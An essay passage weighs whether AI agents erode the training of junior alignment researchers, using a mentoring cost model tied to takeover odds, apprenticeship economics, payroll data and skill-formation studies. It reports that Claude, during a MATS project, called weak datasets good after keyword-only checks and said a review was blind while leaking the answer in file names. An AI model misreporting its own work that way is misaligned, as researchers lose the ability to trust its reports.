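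A small example shows how much depends on the chance that neither has happened by 2030. Suppose a senior researcher spends four hours a week for three years on training her. Out of a 40-hour week, that costs 0.3 years of the senior's own research. Suppose also that, if human alignment researchers still matter in 2030, she goes on to do two years' worth of senior research. Write p for the chance that they still matter. Training her is worth the senior's time when

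2 × p > 0.3

which means when p is above 15%. To get p, multiply the chance that there is no takeover by 2030 by the chance that, without a takeover, hand-off has not happened either.

| Outlook | Takeover by 2030 | No hand-off by 2030, if no takeover | p | Expected gain minus cost, in years of research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast automation | 50% | 20% | 10% | −0.1 |
| Slower automation | 50% | 60% | 30% | +0.3 |
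| Deliberate slowdown | 10% | 90% | 81% | +1.32 |

Only the 50% comes from Christiano. The other figures are invented to show how the answer moves.

Someone who expects OpenAI to meet its target, and hand-off to follow soon after, belongs in the first row and should not train her. Those who expect a takeover can also argue that research done in 2027, before the dangerous systems exist, is worth more than research done in 2030. If it is worth twice as much, p has to reach 30%, and the second row only breaks even. But she will do some useful research before 2030, which lowers the threshold.

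Starter tasks could once make mentoring a junior researcher worthwhile even if she was unlikely to be needed later, because her routine work could fully make up for the mentor's time. AI agents have removed most of that benefit and have also made it less likely that she will be needed.

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a 2025 LessWrong post, offers a partial answer by arguing that even a very incomplete human research agenda can serve as a prompt for later AI researchers, who would otherwise have to choose directions by their own judgement. This is a good reason to pay people to start ambitious work that they can't finish. It helps the fellow less, because an AI can continue an unfinished agenda but can't take over the research taste she is still developing. She benefits only if she has an agenda of her own to write down by 2028.

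### If progress slows

Christiano's figure of near 50% applies if the labs take no proactive steps. According to Patel, he wants them to pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets. Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* that Christiano also spoke in Toronto about the need to be able to slow or stop AI. If he succeeds, the field will need more trained people in 2030 than a plan built on his warning would provide.

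In the example, even a small chance of a slowdown justifies training her. Someone might expect the fast outlook, where p is 10%, but think a deliberate slowdown is possible, where p would be 81%. If they put the chance of a slowdown just above 7%, their average p exceeds 15% and training her is worth the cost. At a 30% chance, the average is 31% and training her returns about twice what it costs. Progress could also slow because AI research proves harder than the labs expect.

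Short pauses by one company matter little here. After its security incident in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it restricted work on its model Astra, and the computing power for that class of model fell by a further 59% in a week. But researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. Only a slowdown lasting years across many labs would change the value of three years of training, and Carlsmith doubts that the world can easily achieve large amounts of restraint. A supporter of Africa's advice could reasonably put the chance of such a slowdown below 7%.

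That supporter would still have to allow for the guess being wrong. The figure of two years' worth of research assumes that other experienced people will be around in 2030. If most organisations have hired only seniors since 2026, she will be one of the few people who can supervise anyone, and her work will be worth more than that. Funders could not make up the shortage quickly. If they recognised a slowdown in 2029 and recruited fellows that year, those fellows would not be ready to mentor until about 2032.

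## The case that juniors will start on harder work

Junior researchers can use AI agents too. A fellow who would once have spent her first month running someone else's evaluation suite can give that job to an agent and spend the month on a question of her own. People who hold the third view expect this to become normal. They think newcomers will still get their training without the routine work, by leading whole projects from the start while agents carry them out. They also expect people who begin on harder problems to become better researchers than those who trained them.

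In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), the economist Luis Rayo describes this outcome for apprentices in general and calls it "a bright future", but he doesn't predict it. He thinks it depends on whether AI raises the value of trained people faster than it takes over beginners' work.

### Fellows who already work this way

In *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* (2026), a fellow who posts as beyarkay describes twelve weeks at MATS, from January to March 2026. The fellow arrived with no PhD, no formal research experience and no practice with GPUs, the chips researchers use to train models. The mentors, Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic, encouraged their fellows to pursue their own ideas, and the team spent about five weeks on small experiments before settling on projects. Claude wrote the fellow's plotting code and small tools for looking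 through data. Every Thursday, beyarkay and a teammate had just under an hour to present the week's experiments and plan the next ones, and the fellow sometimes learned in these meetings that a full day's work had been pointless from the start.

So the weekly meeting, where juniors learn to predict a senior's reaction, continued even though the senior didn't hand out the experiments. The third view depends on this. But this is one person's account of an unusual team, and beyarkay thinks fellows with other mentors typically look at one or two projects for up to two weeks and then get to work.

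AI also helps fellows with theory. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026) extends its author's earlier model of self-sabotage, in which a person's present and future selves work against each other. The post came from a MATS extension project that Richard Ngo mentored, and its author developed the mathematics with substantial help from AI.

A newcomer can lead a project with agents only if somebody pays for the experiments the agents run, and MATS has been paying for larger projects. In beyarkay's cohort, each fellow had $1,000 a week for computing power. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS offers up to $16,000 a month on its technical tracks, or about $3,700 a week. Before the programme, beyarkay expected to pay for such experiments out of an ordinary salary, but afterwards thought this was largely impossible. A few fellows who trained models with reinforcement learning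 spent more than $40,000 in three months.

Neel Nanda, who mentors at MATS, is more cautious about where beginners should start. In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, a guide to studying the inner workings of models, he tells them to use language models extensively and to spend two to four weeks on projects of one to five days each. Because learning to have good ideas takes very long, he also tells them to "cheat" on early projects by picking something well scoped, such as an extension of a published paper. His beginners run their own projects from the first week but take their questions from existing work. He was struck by how much better his MATS scholars were than those of six months earlier, though better tools and stronger applicants may each explain part of the improvement.

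Seniors can also use the tools that let juniors work alone. Early in 2026, the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos (quoted in Willison, 2026) said he used to explore an idea by putting something together clumsily himself or asking a student to run a quick test, and they would go deeper if the result looked promising. Now he gets the first answer from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without taking up anyone's time. His student can do the same with her own ideas, but he has one less reason to talk to her.

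### What the junior still has to offer

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) uses an economic model of one senior and one junior to study whether the senior keeps teaching. As in Ide's model, the junior has no money, so she works in exchange for her training.

AI changes this bargain in two ways. It does the simplest work almost for free, so a beginner who can do nothing else has nothing to offer in return. Rayo calls this raising the floor. AI also makes knowledgeable people more productive, which raises the ceiling. There is more to learn, and an advanced trainee is worth more to the senior while still learning.

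Rayo's example for Kellogg Insight is a law firm. Junior associates skip the paperwork and start on advanced work that the firm can bill at a higher rate, but they also finish their training sooner, so the partners profit from them for a shorter time. If AI makes well-trained associates productive enough, the partners more than make up for the lost months of profit.

Garicano and Rayo reduce this race to the expertise leverage ratio, which is the output of a fully trained person divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to beat AI. If the ratio is above e, about 2.72, the senior is sure to gain at least as much from training the novice as before AI. Below e, this is not guaranteed, and further progress in AI can make the training arrangement collapse.

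Garicano and Rayo word the ratio differently in different versions. In one, they divide the value a trained person produces with AI by what AI produces alone. Garicano (2025) does the same in *AI and the Future of Talent*, a set of conference slides, and calls the result the "rule of e". The wordings agree if a novice who just beats AI produces about as much as AI does. They differ if using AI also makes that novice more productive, because her output is then higher than AI's alone, and dividing by it gives a smaller ratio.

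### The simplest case

A small example shows where e comes from. Suppose a trainee who knows x produces x per year, and a fully trained person produces X per year. The senior can pass on knowledge instantly and at no cost. The trainee is unpaid and can leave at any time. Both discount the future at a rate r, so a payoff t years away counts for exp(−rt) of its value.

If the trainee leaves at time t, she produces x(t) every year from then on, which is worth x(t) / r to her. If she stays until training ends at time T, she produces X every year after that, which at time t is worth (X / r) × exp(−r(T − t)). She stays as long as staying is worth at least as much as leaving. The senior keeps her output during training and so wants her to know as much as possible without walking out. That means releasing knowledge until the two values are equal:

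x(t) = X × exp(−r(T − t))

Her knowledge grows at the rate r, which exactly cancels the discounting, so every moment of training is worth the same to the senior at the start. Over the whole training period the senior gains

T × X × exp(−rT)

Longer training gives the senior more years of output, but the trainee has to start out knowing less, because otherwise she would leave early. The senior gains the most when training lasts T = 1/r years and the trainee starts with knowledge X / e. With r = 0.5 and X = 1, training lasts 2 years and the senior gains 0.74.

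This agrees with the original model in *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013), which uses separate periods instead of continuous time. There, too, the novice first receives enough knowledge, free, to produce 1/e of full output, and the value of her knowledge then grows at the interest rate. The published version (Garicano and Rayo, 2017) calls this the "1/e rule". With the same discounting, the 2013 formula gives a gain of 0.74 and three periods, and the novice works for the expert in the first two. *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (Fudenberg and Rayo, 2017) also finds that training lasts 1/r years in continuous time, provided the employer doesn't overwork the trainee on skilled tasks.

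If AI does all work below a level a for free, a trainee who knows less than a adds nothing, so useful training has to start at a or above. If a is lower than X / e (equivalently, if X / a is greater than e), the senior would have started her above a anyway, so nothing changes. If a is higher, she starts at a, training lasts only ln(X / a) / r years, and the senior gains a × ln(X / a) / r. The 2013 paper has the same threshold for novices who arrive with some knowledge, which affects the arrangement only if they can produce more than 1/e of full output.

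All rows in this table use r = 0.5.

| Situation | a | X | X / a | Years of training | Senior's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 0 | 1 | – | 2 | 0.74 |
| AI takes over beginners' work | 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| AI also makes trained people 27% more productive | 0.8 | 1.27 | 1.59 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| AI also makes trained people twice as productive | 0.8 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.47 |
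| AI then catches up with most of what they know | 1.8 | 2 | 1.11 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

Training can still be worthwhile when the ratio is well below e, the threshold for the guarantee. When trained people become twice as productive, the ratio is 2.5, which fails the test, yet the senior gains twice as much as before AI. In this example, a ratio of about 1.6 is enough to leave the senior no worse off. But the favorable rows hold only while a stays constant. Once AI can do 90% of what a trained person does, training shrinks to about eleven weeks and the gain falls to half its pre-AI level.

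In this model, shorter training leaves the trainee better off, because the senior teaches slowly only in order to be paid. A trainee who starts at 0.8 and finishes in under six months does better than one who starts at 0.37 and works unpaid for two years. She loses only if the senior stops teaching altogether, which can happen if teaching has a cost. If that cost is 0.5, the senior still came out ahead by 0.24 before AI. With AI at 0.8 and trained people no more productive than before, the senior's gain of 0.36 doesn't cover the cost, so the senior takes nobody. Garicano also warns in his slides that, below e, collapse is more likely where it is expensive to bring newcomers up to speed.

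The sooner people expect AI to make human researchers unnecessary, the higher r is, because a yearly chance that one's skills become worthless works like a higher discount rate. The threshold e doesn't depend on r, but the length of training and the gain do. At r = 1, even without any automation, training lasts one year and brings the senior 0.37, which would not cover a cost of 0.5.

The model's least realistic assumption for research is that knowledge passes instantly. Before AI, the senior gave the trainee 37% of full knowledge on the first day. With AI at 0.8, the senior has to give her 80%, and in alignment much of that is research taste, which nobody knows how to teach in a day. If reaching 80% takes a year of practice, she produces nothing of value during that year and somebody has to pay for it. Rayo's preferred solution is for universities to teach more general principles, so that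 people arrive already able to do what AI can't.

To apply Rayo's test, an organisation would take the ratio of what a highly trained person produces with AI to what AI produces alone. The one similar comparison in alignment is a test by Chen and colleagues, in which agents did about as well when working from their own ideas as from a researcher's. On that kind of problem, with an automatic score and no researcher steering the work afterwards, the ratio looks close to 1, and training people for it would not be worthwhile. The ratio could be far higher for deciding whether a test of deception measures deception, but nobody has a way to score that work.

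### Who pays, and who benefits

Alignment fellowships fund part of their fellows' training, so fellows don't have to get all of it in exchange for their work. MATS pays its fellows a stipend, and Anthropic gives its own fellows about $15,000 a month in computing power, along with mentors from its staff. A fellow with a stipend can spend a month learning something that isn't yet useful to her mentor.

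The mentor still has to want to teach her. Mentors have full-time jobs, and beyarkay thinks they take part to get research done that they couldn't otherwise do, because they like teaching and working with new people, or both. AI agents weaken only the first motive, since a mentor can now get some of that research from an agent. In the example where teaching costs 0.5 and brings in 0.36, a mentor will still go ahead if enjoying the teaching, or thinking the field needs it, is worth at least 0.14 to them. That may be why the old arrangement has held up better in fellowships than it might in a law firm. The mentors for the January cohort include researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research.

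Labs have another reason to hold back. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in the 1960s that employers won't pay to teach skills that are useful elsewhere, because a rival that didn't pay for the training can poach the worker with a slightly higher wage. His solution was for workers to pay for their own training, for example by accepting low wages. Garicano and Rayo showed how this can work even when trainees have no savings and are free to leave. The firm teaches them a little at a time, and they stay to learn the rest.

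In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano argues that AI brings back the problem of firms paying to train workers who may then leave. A law firm could bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, so it recovered the cost of training her before anyone could hire her away. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm pays the full cost of her training and may still lose her after five years.

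Alignment skills are highly portable. A researcher who has learned at one organisation to notice when a probe is picking up the wrong signal can do it the next day at another, and a non-profit can rarely match a lab's salary. Unlike in other fields, though, many funders don't mind if the people they train leave for another employer. According to MATS, most of its alumni stay in the field, and around 10% have co-founded start-ups there. For a donor who wants more alignment research, it hardly matters which organisation employs them. Competing labs also lend mentors to MATS, which comes close to the consortium Garicano proposes, in which rivals share both the cost of training people and the benefit.

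Donors do lose when someone whose training they funded goes to work on making AI more powerful. As beyarkay reads it, MATS offers its paid extension partly to keep fellows who need to pay rent from taking the first well-paid job of that kind. The extension also gives fellows more training time, which mentors would have less reason to provide on their own as agents improve.

### Whether juniors can direct agents

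Money and willing mentors don't help if newcomers can't direct agents well. The hiring managers in the MATS interviews thought that senior engineers got far more out of agents than juniors did. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides much larger evidence on this point. It analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated each person's apparent knowledge of the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The study counted a session as a verified success if it achieved what the person wanted and left hard evidence, such as passing tests.

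Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and people rated intermediate or higher in 28 to 33%. The relative gap was wider in sessions that ran into trouble, where novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions without having written any code, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. The researchers compared sessions involving the same kind of work, at about the same estimated value and in the same month, so the gap doesn't simply come from experts choosing different tasks.

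This supports the hiring managers, but it also partly supports the third view. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, and a working grasp of the subject was nearly as good as mastery. Knowing the subject mattered more than being a programmer, since people in software jobs succeeded only slightly more often than others. A fellow who has read widely and run a few small projects of her own may already have reached the intermediate level.

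This is less reassuring for research for two reasons. First, Claude judged people's knowledge from the same transcripts that recorded their success, partly by whether the person corrected Claude or Claude corrected the person. Someone whose session happened to go well may therefore have looked more expert. Second, passing tests are a good sign in software but a much weaker one in alignment, where a flawed experiment can run without errors.

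The retrospective from MATS gives examples of flawed experiments that ran without errors. When asked to produce a dataset of replies showing a certain trait and then check it, Claude would report that the data were good. But when beyarkay read the replies, the trait was often weak, or the replies talked about the trait instead of showing it. Sometimes Claude had checked only by searching for words that seemed likely to go with the trait. The fellow also wanted blind reviews, in which a second copy of the model would guess which behaviour a dataset showed. Claude frequently put the name of the behaviour in the file name, so the reviewer could see the answer, and then reported that the review had been blind.

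A newcomer caught these errors, which counts in favour of letting newcomers run projects. But beyarkay wrote in a reply to a commenter that the pattern looked like a series of one-off flukes until quite late in the programme. The fellow found it by reading the data, helped by a small program that displayed them clearly. Juniors did the same work when they cleaned datasets for other people, but here it served the fellow's own project. A junior who leads a project can still learn from the dull parts, as long as she does some of them herself instead of relying on an agent's report that everything is fine.

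A harder problem, raised in Brookings' *Borrowed expertise*, is that today's productive seniors direct AI well because they built their judgement before it existed, over years of work that nobody could delegate. Their success shows that good judgement makes agents more useful, but not that tomorrow's seniors can acquire that judgement while using agents.

Garicano uses the term "supervision threshold" for the point at which a person can oversee AI instead of competing with it, and he expects it to keep rising. A fellow who needs most of twelve weeks to learn that Claude's blind reviews aren't blind may need longer with a later model whose mistakes are subtler. The small gap between intermediate and expert users helps juniors in their first months but hurts them in later years. If a competent person with an agent does almost as well as an expert with one, the senior has little left to teach,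 and in Garicano and Rayo's terms the ceiling is low. Longer training is worthwhile where experts are far ahead of competent people. In alignment, that is most likely in choosing questions and judging ambiguous results, which are the hardest tasks to give to a beginner.

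## What payroll data show about young workers in AI-exposed jobs

If AI agents are taking away the work that trains people, we would expect employers to be hiring fewer beginners wherever AI can do beginners' tasks, but if beginners are moving on to harder work, employers should still want them. Alignment research is too small a field to test this well, but American payroll data cover millions of workers in jobs that AI can partly do.

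### The ADP study

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used anonymised records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million US workers. They kept only firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that a firm joining or leaving ADP would not look like a change in employment. This left 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. To check earlier trends, they used a second set of firms with records going back to 2018.

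ADP matches each job title to an official occupation. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors sorted these occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do or speed up. Their main measure comes from a 2024 study by Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate the tasks that make up each occupation. The headline figure counts the top two groups, which include software developers, as AI-exposed. Nursing aides are among the less exposed.

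Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three groups. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the exposed occupations also grew by about 10%. These older workers are a rough control, because a bad year for software firms should have hurt them too. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth still grew by about 4%, so the study gives no sign of widespread job losses.

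### From 13% to 19%

The study has had three headline figures in a year, and they don't all measure the same thing.

| Version | Data up to | Measure | Figure for ages 22 to 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | July 2025 | Relative decline, with firm-level controls | 13% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | Relative decline, with firm-level controls | 16% |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | Kept-pace shortfall | 19% |
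| August 2026, restating the earlier data | July 2025 | Kept-pace shortfall | 15% |

The first two figures come from a regression that compares more and less exposed jobs after removing anything that affected a whole firm in a given month, such as a lost contract. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) put the 16% at the top of the November version. The third figure, the kept-pace shortfall, is simpler. It measures how far employment of a group lies below where it would be had it grown like that of less exposed peers:

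1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19

Young workers hold 11% fewer AI-exposed jobs than in November 2022. If the number had kept pace, it would be 10% higher than it was then, so it is now 81% of what it would have been.

On the newer measure, the shortfall grew from 15% to 19% over eleven months of data, so the figures of 13%, 16% and 19% should not be read as three equal steps. The economists say they prefer this measure because it requires no modelling choices. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that the estimates with firm-level controls became more sensitive to the regression setup after they improved their data processing. The older figures are therefore less reliable, though they show the same trend.

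The 19% shortfall also does not measure the share of young workers who lost a job. Almost half of it comes from growth in the less exposed comparison group, and anyone who takes a less exposed job instead of an exposed one counts twice, since one group shrinks and the other grows. In November 2022, about 57 of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 were in exposed occupations. If five of them had moved to less exposed ones, the groups would have gone from 57 and 43 to 52 and 48, an 18% shortfall with everyone still employed. In the real data, the groups went to about 51 and 47, so total employment at these ages fell by only 2%.

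Switching probably doesn't explain most of the gap, though. Employment in less exposed occupations grew in every age group, by 5 to 16%, so the 10% growth among young workers is not unusual, and much of it would likely have happened without switching.

For a field that trains people on the job, it hardly matters whether the beginners it lacks are unemployed or working elsewhere. In Ide's model, too, the harm occurs even though no one loses a job.

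### Fewer hires at the same pay

In the most AI-exposed jobs, firms mostly kept the young workers they had but hired fewer new ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers left these jobs less often than before 2022, and that departures fell at least as much there as in the least exposed jobs. A gap in hiring between the two groups of jobs opened after 2022.

An equivalent loss in alignment would be hard to notice. A mentor would take two fellows instead of three, or a team would not advertise a junior post, but no fellow would be dismissed. The loss would show up only when comparing one year's numbers with another's.

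Pay has moved much less than employment. Among new hires aged 22 to 25, starting pay adjusted for inflation shows no clear relationship with AI exposure. This is hard to reconcile with economic models of apprenticeship, in which novices accept low pay in exchange for training. If AI lowered the value of beginners' work, some of them should have offered to work for less, and starting pay should have fallen in exposed jobs. Perhaps employers are reluctant to cut starting salaries, or the cuts came in bonuses and equity, which the records leave out. But if pay can't adjust, a firm whose beginners are no longer worth their salary will stop hiring them. Pay is also inflexible in fellowships such as MATS, which offers a fixed stipend, so applicants can't win a place by offering to take less.

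### Automation and complementary use

The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. The economists measured this with the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude by occupational task and by how people use the model. Use counts as automation when someone gives Claude a task and takes back the result, and as complementary when they work through drafts with Claude, learn from it or ask it to check their work.

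The economists included automation, complementary use and overall usage in a single regression. Employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10% lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation, or 8% lower with more recent usage data. The effect shrank with age, to less than 1% for workers over 50. Complementary use was associated with about 2.4% more growth for workers aged 41 to 49 and 1.5% more for those over 50, with no significant difference for the youngest group.

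If the third view is right and working alongside AI makes beginners more valuable, employers should be hiring more of them where complementary use is common. A simple comparison gives some support, because the occupations with the most complementary use were among the fastest-growing for young workers. But when the regression separates complementary use from automation, the measurable gain is among workers over 40.

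This doesn't refute the third view, because the index doesn't record who is delegating. It counts automation both when a senior researcher gives an evaluation suite to Claude instead of to a fellow and when a fellow gives the suite to Claude so that she can work on her own question. The juniors described by the third view would delegate all day, and their conversations would look the same as those that replaced juniors. The regression does show that employers have so far ended up with fewer young workers in the occupations where people delegate most.

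Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that AI replaces written-down knowledge, which is most of what new graduates bring, and complements the tacit knowledge of experienced staff. They tested this with rough indices of how much each occupation relies on each kind of knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on written-down knowledge, but this result is no longer significant after adjusting for how many workers have degrees. Experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, and this result remains significant after the same adjustment. The second result fits what the hiring managers in the MATS interviews wanted, but the indices classify whole occupations and don't measure how workers acquired their knowledge.

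### How much of it AI caused

The economists do not claim that AI caused the gap. They call their results descriptive and give several reasons for caution.

Young workers' employment in more and less exposed jobs was already diverging before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, their employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. By November 2022, this relative employment had fallen back to its 2018–2019 level, and it then fell about 17 points further. Part of the drop since the 2020 peak is therefore the end of a boom, but that alone would not explain why the fall has continued for more than three years since late 2022.

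Education is a bigger problem because AI-exposed jobs tend to be graduate jobs, so anything that hurt young graduates after the pandemic would look like an effect of AI. The table shows the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from November 2022 to June 2026, in percentage points. It uses the set of firms with data going back to 2018.

| Age | No controls | Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation |
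| --- | --- | --- |
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

Controlling for education halves the gap for the youngest group, and the remaining 9.1 points are only weakly significant. In the firms observed since 2021, the gap falls from 19.3 to 5.9 points, and the remaining gap could easily be due to chance. If graduate jobs did badly because disrupted schooling made new graduates less employable, the smaller estimates are better. But if they did badly because AI is good at what universities teach, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect, and the larger estimates are closer to the truth.

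Alignment research recruits mostly graduates, so the most relevant comparison is between graduate occupations. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have a degree, young workers' employment fell overall, and the more exposed occupations did only slightly worse than the less exposed ones. That weakens the case that AI caused the decline in these occupations. But no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so the comparison includes none of the least exposed jobs.

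From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP records but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. The survey figure's margin of error includes zero. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, the two gaps nearly match, at 23.1 points in the ADP records and 21.3 in the survey. AI labs and research organisations are much more like this last group than like hospitals, so the weaker survey result is less reassuring for alignment than it first appears.

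The gap hardly changes when the economists leave out technology firms or computer occupations, or when they account for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. They also reject remote work as a full explanation, but Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that it accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. If firms hire fewer juniors because they are hard to teach remotely, the shortage of junior jobs is due more to the difficulty of supervision than to automation, and a fellowship that brings fellows and mentors into one office already addresses part of the problem.

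### Evidence from other studies

The Banque de France published similar findings in October 2026. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports figures for more than 1,500 occupations. Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed, a gap of 20.8 points, compared with 3.8 points in an older group. Hiring of the younger group in the most exposed occupations was about 22% lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed (1 − 0.717/0.925).

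That 22% isn't comparable with the American 19%, because the French figures count new hires and the ADP figures count all employees, but the pattern is similar. Bergeaud and colleagues also found that fewer contracts are ending, and that firms reporting intensive AI use have about the same total employment as other firms. An employer can hire fewer beginners without its headcount changing much.

Statistics Canada has found less evidence of an AI effect. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) reported that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. They warned that some trends began before AI tools were widespread, and that the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States could all have affected employment. Another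 Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The Bank of Canada sees no broad change in the labour market so far, but thinks people may find it harder than in 2019 to get jobs in the most exposed occupations.

American unemployment figures also look stable. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump from earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who say they want a job but aren't officially unemployed adds nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader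 rate showed no significant increase either.

Their result and the ADP result can both be right. A graduate who wanted to be a software developer and now manages a shop counts as employed in the household survey but isn't among the developers in the payroll records. In the ADP data, total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only 2%, so we wouldn't expect a surge in unemployment. The payroll measure is more useful for studying who gets trained, because it shows what kind of work young people are doing.

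### What carries over to alignment research

The ADP records have no category for alignment researchers. A researcher at an AI lab would appear under a broader occupation, such as software developer, and a fellow on a stipend may not appear at all. The main sample also leaves out almost every specialist alignment organisation, because it includes only firms that have been ADP clients since January 2021. MATS began in late 2021 and Resolution in 2026. The economists got similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but few firms in the data have fewer than ten employees, and many alignment groups are about that small. Research they cite suggests that new companies built around AI tend to be leaner and employ more senior people, which would fit Resolution's hiring plan.

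The large gap is at ages 22 to 25, but many fellows arrive after a PhD or several years in another job. They are closer to the 26-to-30 group, where the gap is under five points and not significant. Fellows are also highly selected, because more people want places than mentors can take. Employers who cut junior hiring usually turn away the weakest candidates first, and few fellows would have been among them. So it would be wrong to take 19% as a forecast for fellowships.

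Even so, alignment depends on the jobs that are shrinking. Residencies and engineering posts in labs go to people who already have skills, which many of them gained as junior software developers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in the November 2025 version that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. A 22-year-old who couldn't get a developer job in 2024 will not have four years' engineering experience in 2028, when an alignment team might want it. If the missing beginners never catch up, the gap should start to appear in the 26-to-30 row of the table over the next few years. In the short run, fellowships may get more applications from talented graduates because the market for junior developers is poor.

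Payroll data mostly cover businesses that sell something and hire when the work is profitable. Alignment has been growing on grants, such as the $160 million for Resolution, so its number of juniors could rise even while agents reduce the need for them. As an invented example, suppose funding for alignment research grew by 50% over two years and junior places by 20%. Fellowship directors would see their programmes expand, yet the kept-pace shortfall would be 1 − 1.2/1.5, or 20%. Growing cohorts therefore wouldn't disprove the first view. A shortfall wouldn't prove it either, because the lack of supervisors that Teichman's interviewees described could also cause one.

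Testing the field directly would require annual counts of fellowship places, applicants and junior openings from 2024 to 2026, compared with senior openings and funding over the same years. MATS's count of more than 527 researchers since late 2021 is cumulative, so it doesn't show whether recent growth has kept up with funding. Junior openings matter most, because donor funding for fellowships can easily mask a fall in demand. If fellowship places grew while junior openings stayed flat, donors would be paying to train people for jobs that organisations had not added. If junior openings grew as fast as senior ones, the ADP pattern would not have reached the field yet.

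The ADP payroll records end in June 2026, and the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents finish unaided doubled between March and October. Most hiring decisions that take current agents into account will show up only in later data.

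## How much novices learn when AI does part of the work

Payroll records show who gets hired but not what they learn on the job. The three views of alignment's future differ most on whether newcomers can gain skill without doing the routine work themselves.

Nobody seems to have tested this on alignment researchers. The nearest experiments concern programmers, students and people solving puzzles.

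### Learning a new library with a chat assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers learn a new tool as well with an AI's help as without it. Shen did the work as an Anthropic fellow. They recruited 52 people through a crowd-work platform and paid each $150. All had used Python for over a year and had tried AI coding assistants. None had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once.

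After a short warm-up without AI, participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They wrote a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had written instructions and could search the web. A random half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and would write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It covered finding bugs, reading code and Trio's main ideas, but not writing code.

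Anthropic reports that the group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, a gap of about 0.74 standard deviations (d = 0.738). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person without AI did better than about 77% of those with it. If the assistant made no difference, a gap this large would turn up about once in a hundred such experiments (p = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, so the 17-point gap may be slightly high.

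AI didn't clearly save time either. People with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391). But everyone with the assistant finished, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second task.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions. The median participant without AI hit three errors, and the median participant with it hit one. Many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so people who fixed them were learning what the quiz later tested. Shen and Tamkin think this explains much of the difference in scores. It is some direct evidence for the assumption in Ide's model that routine work trains people.

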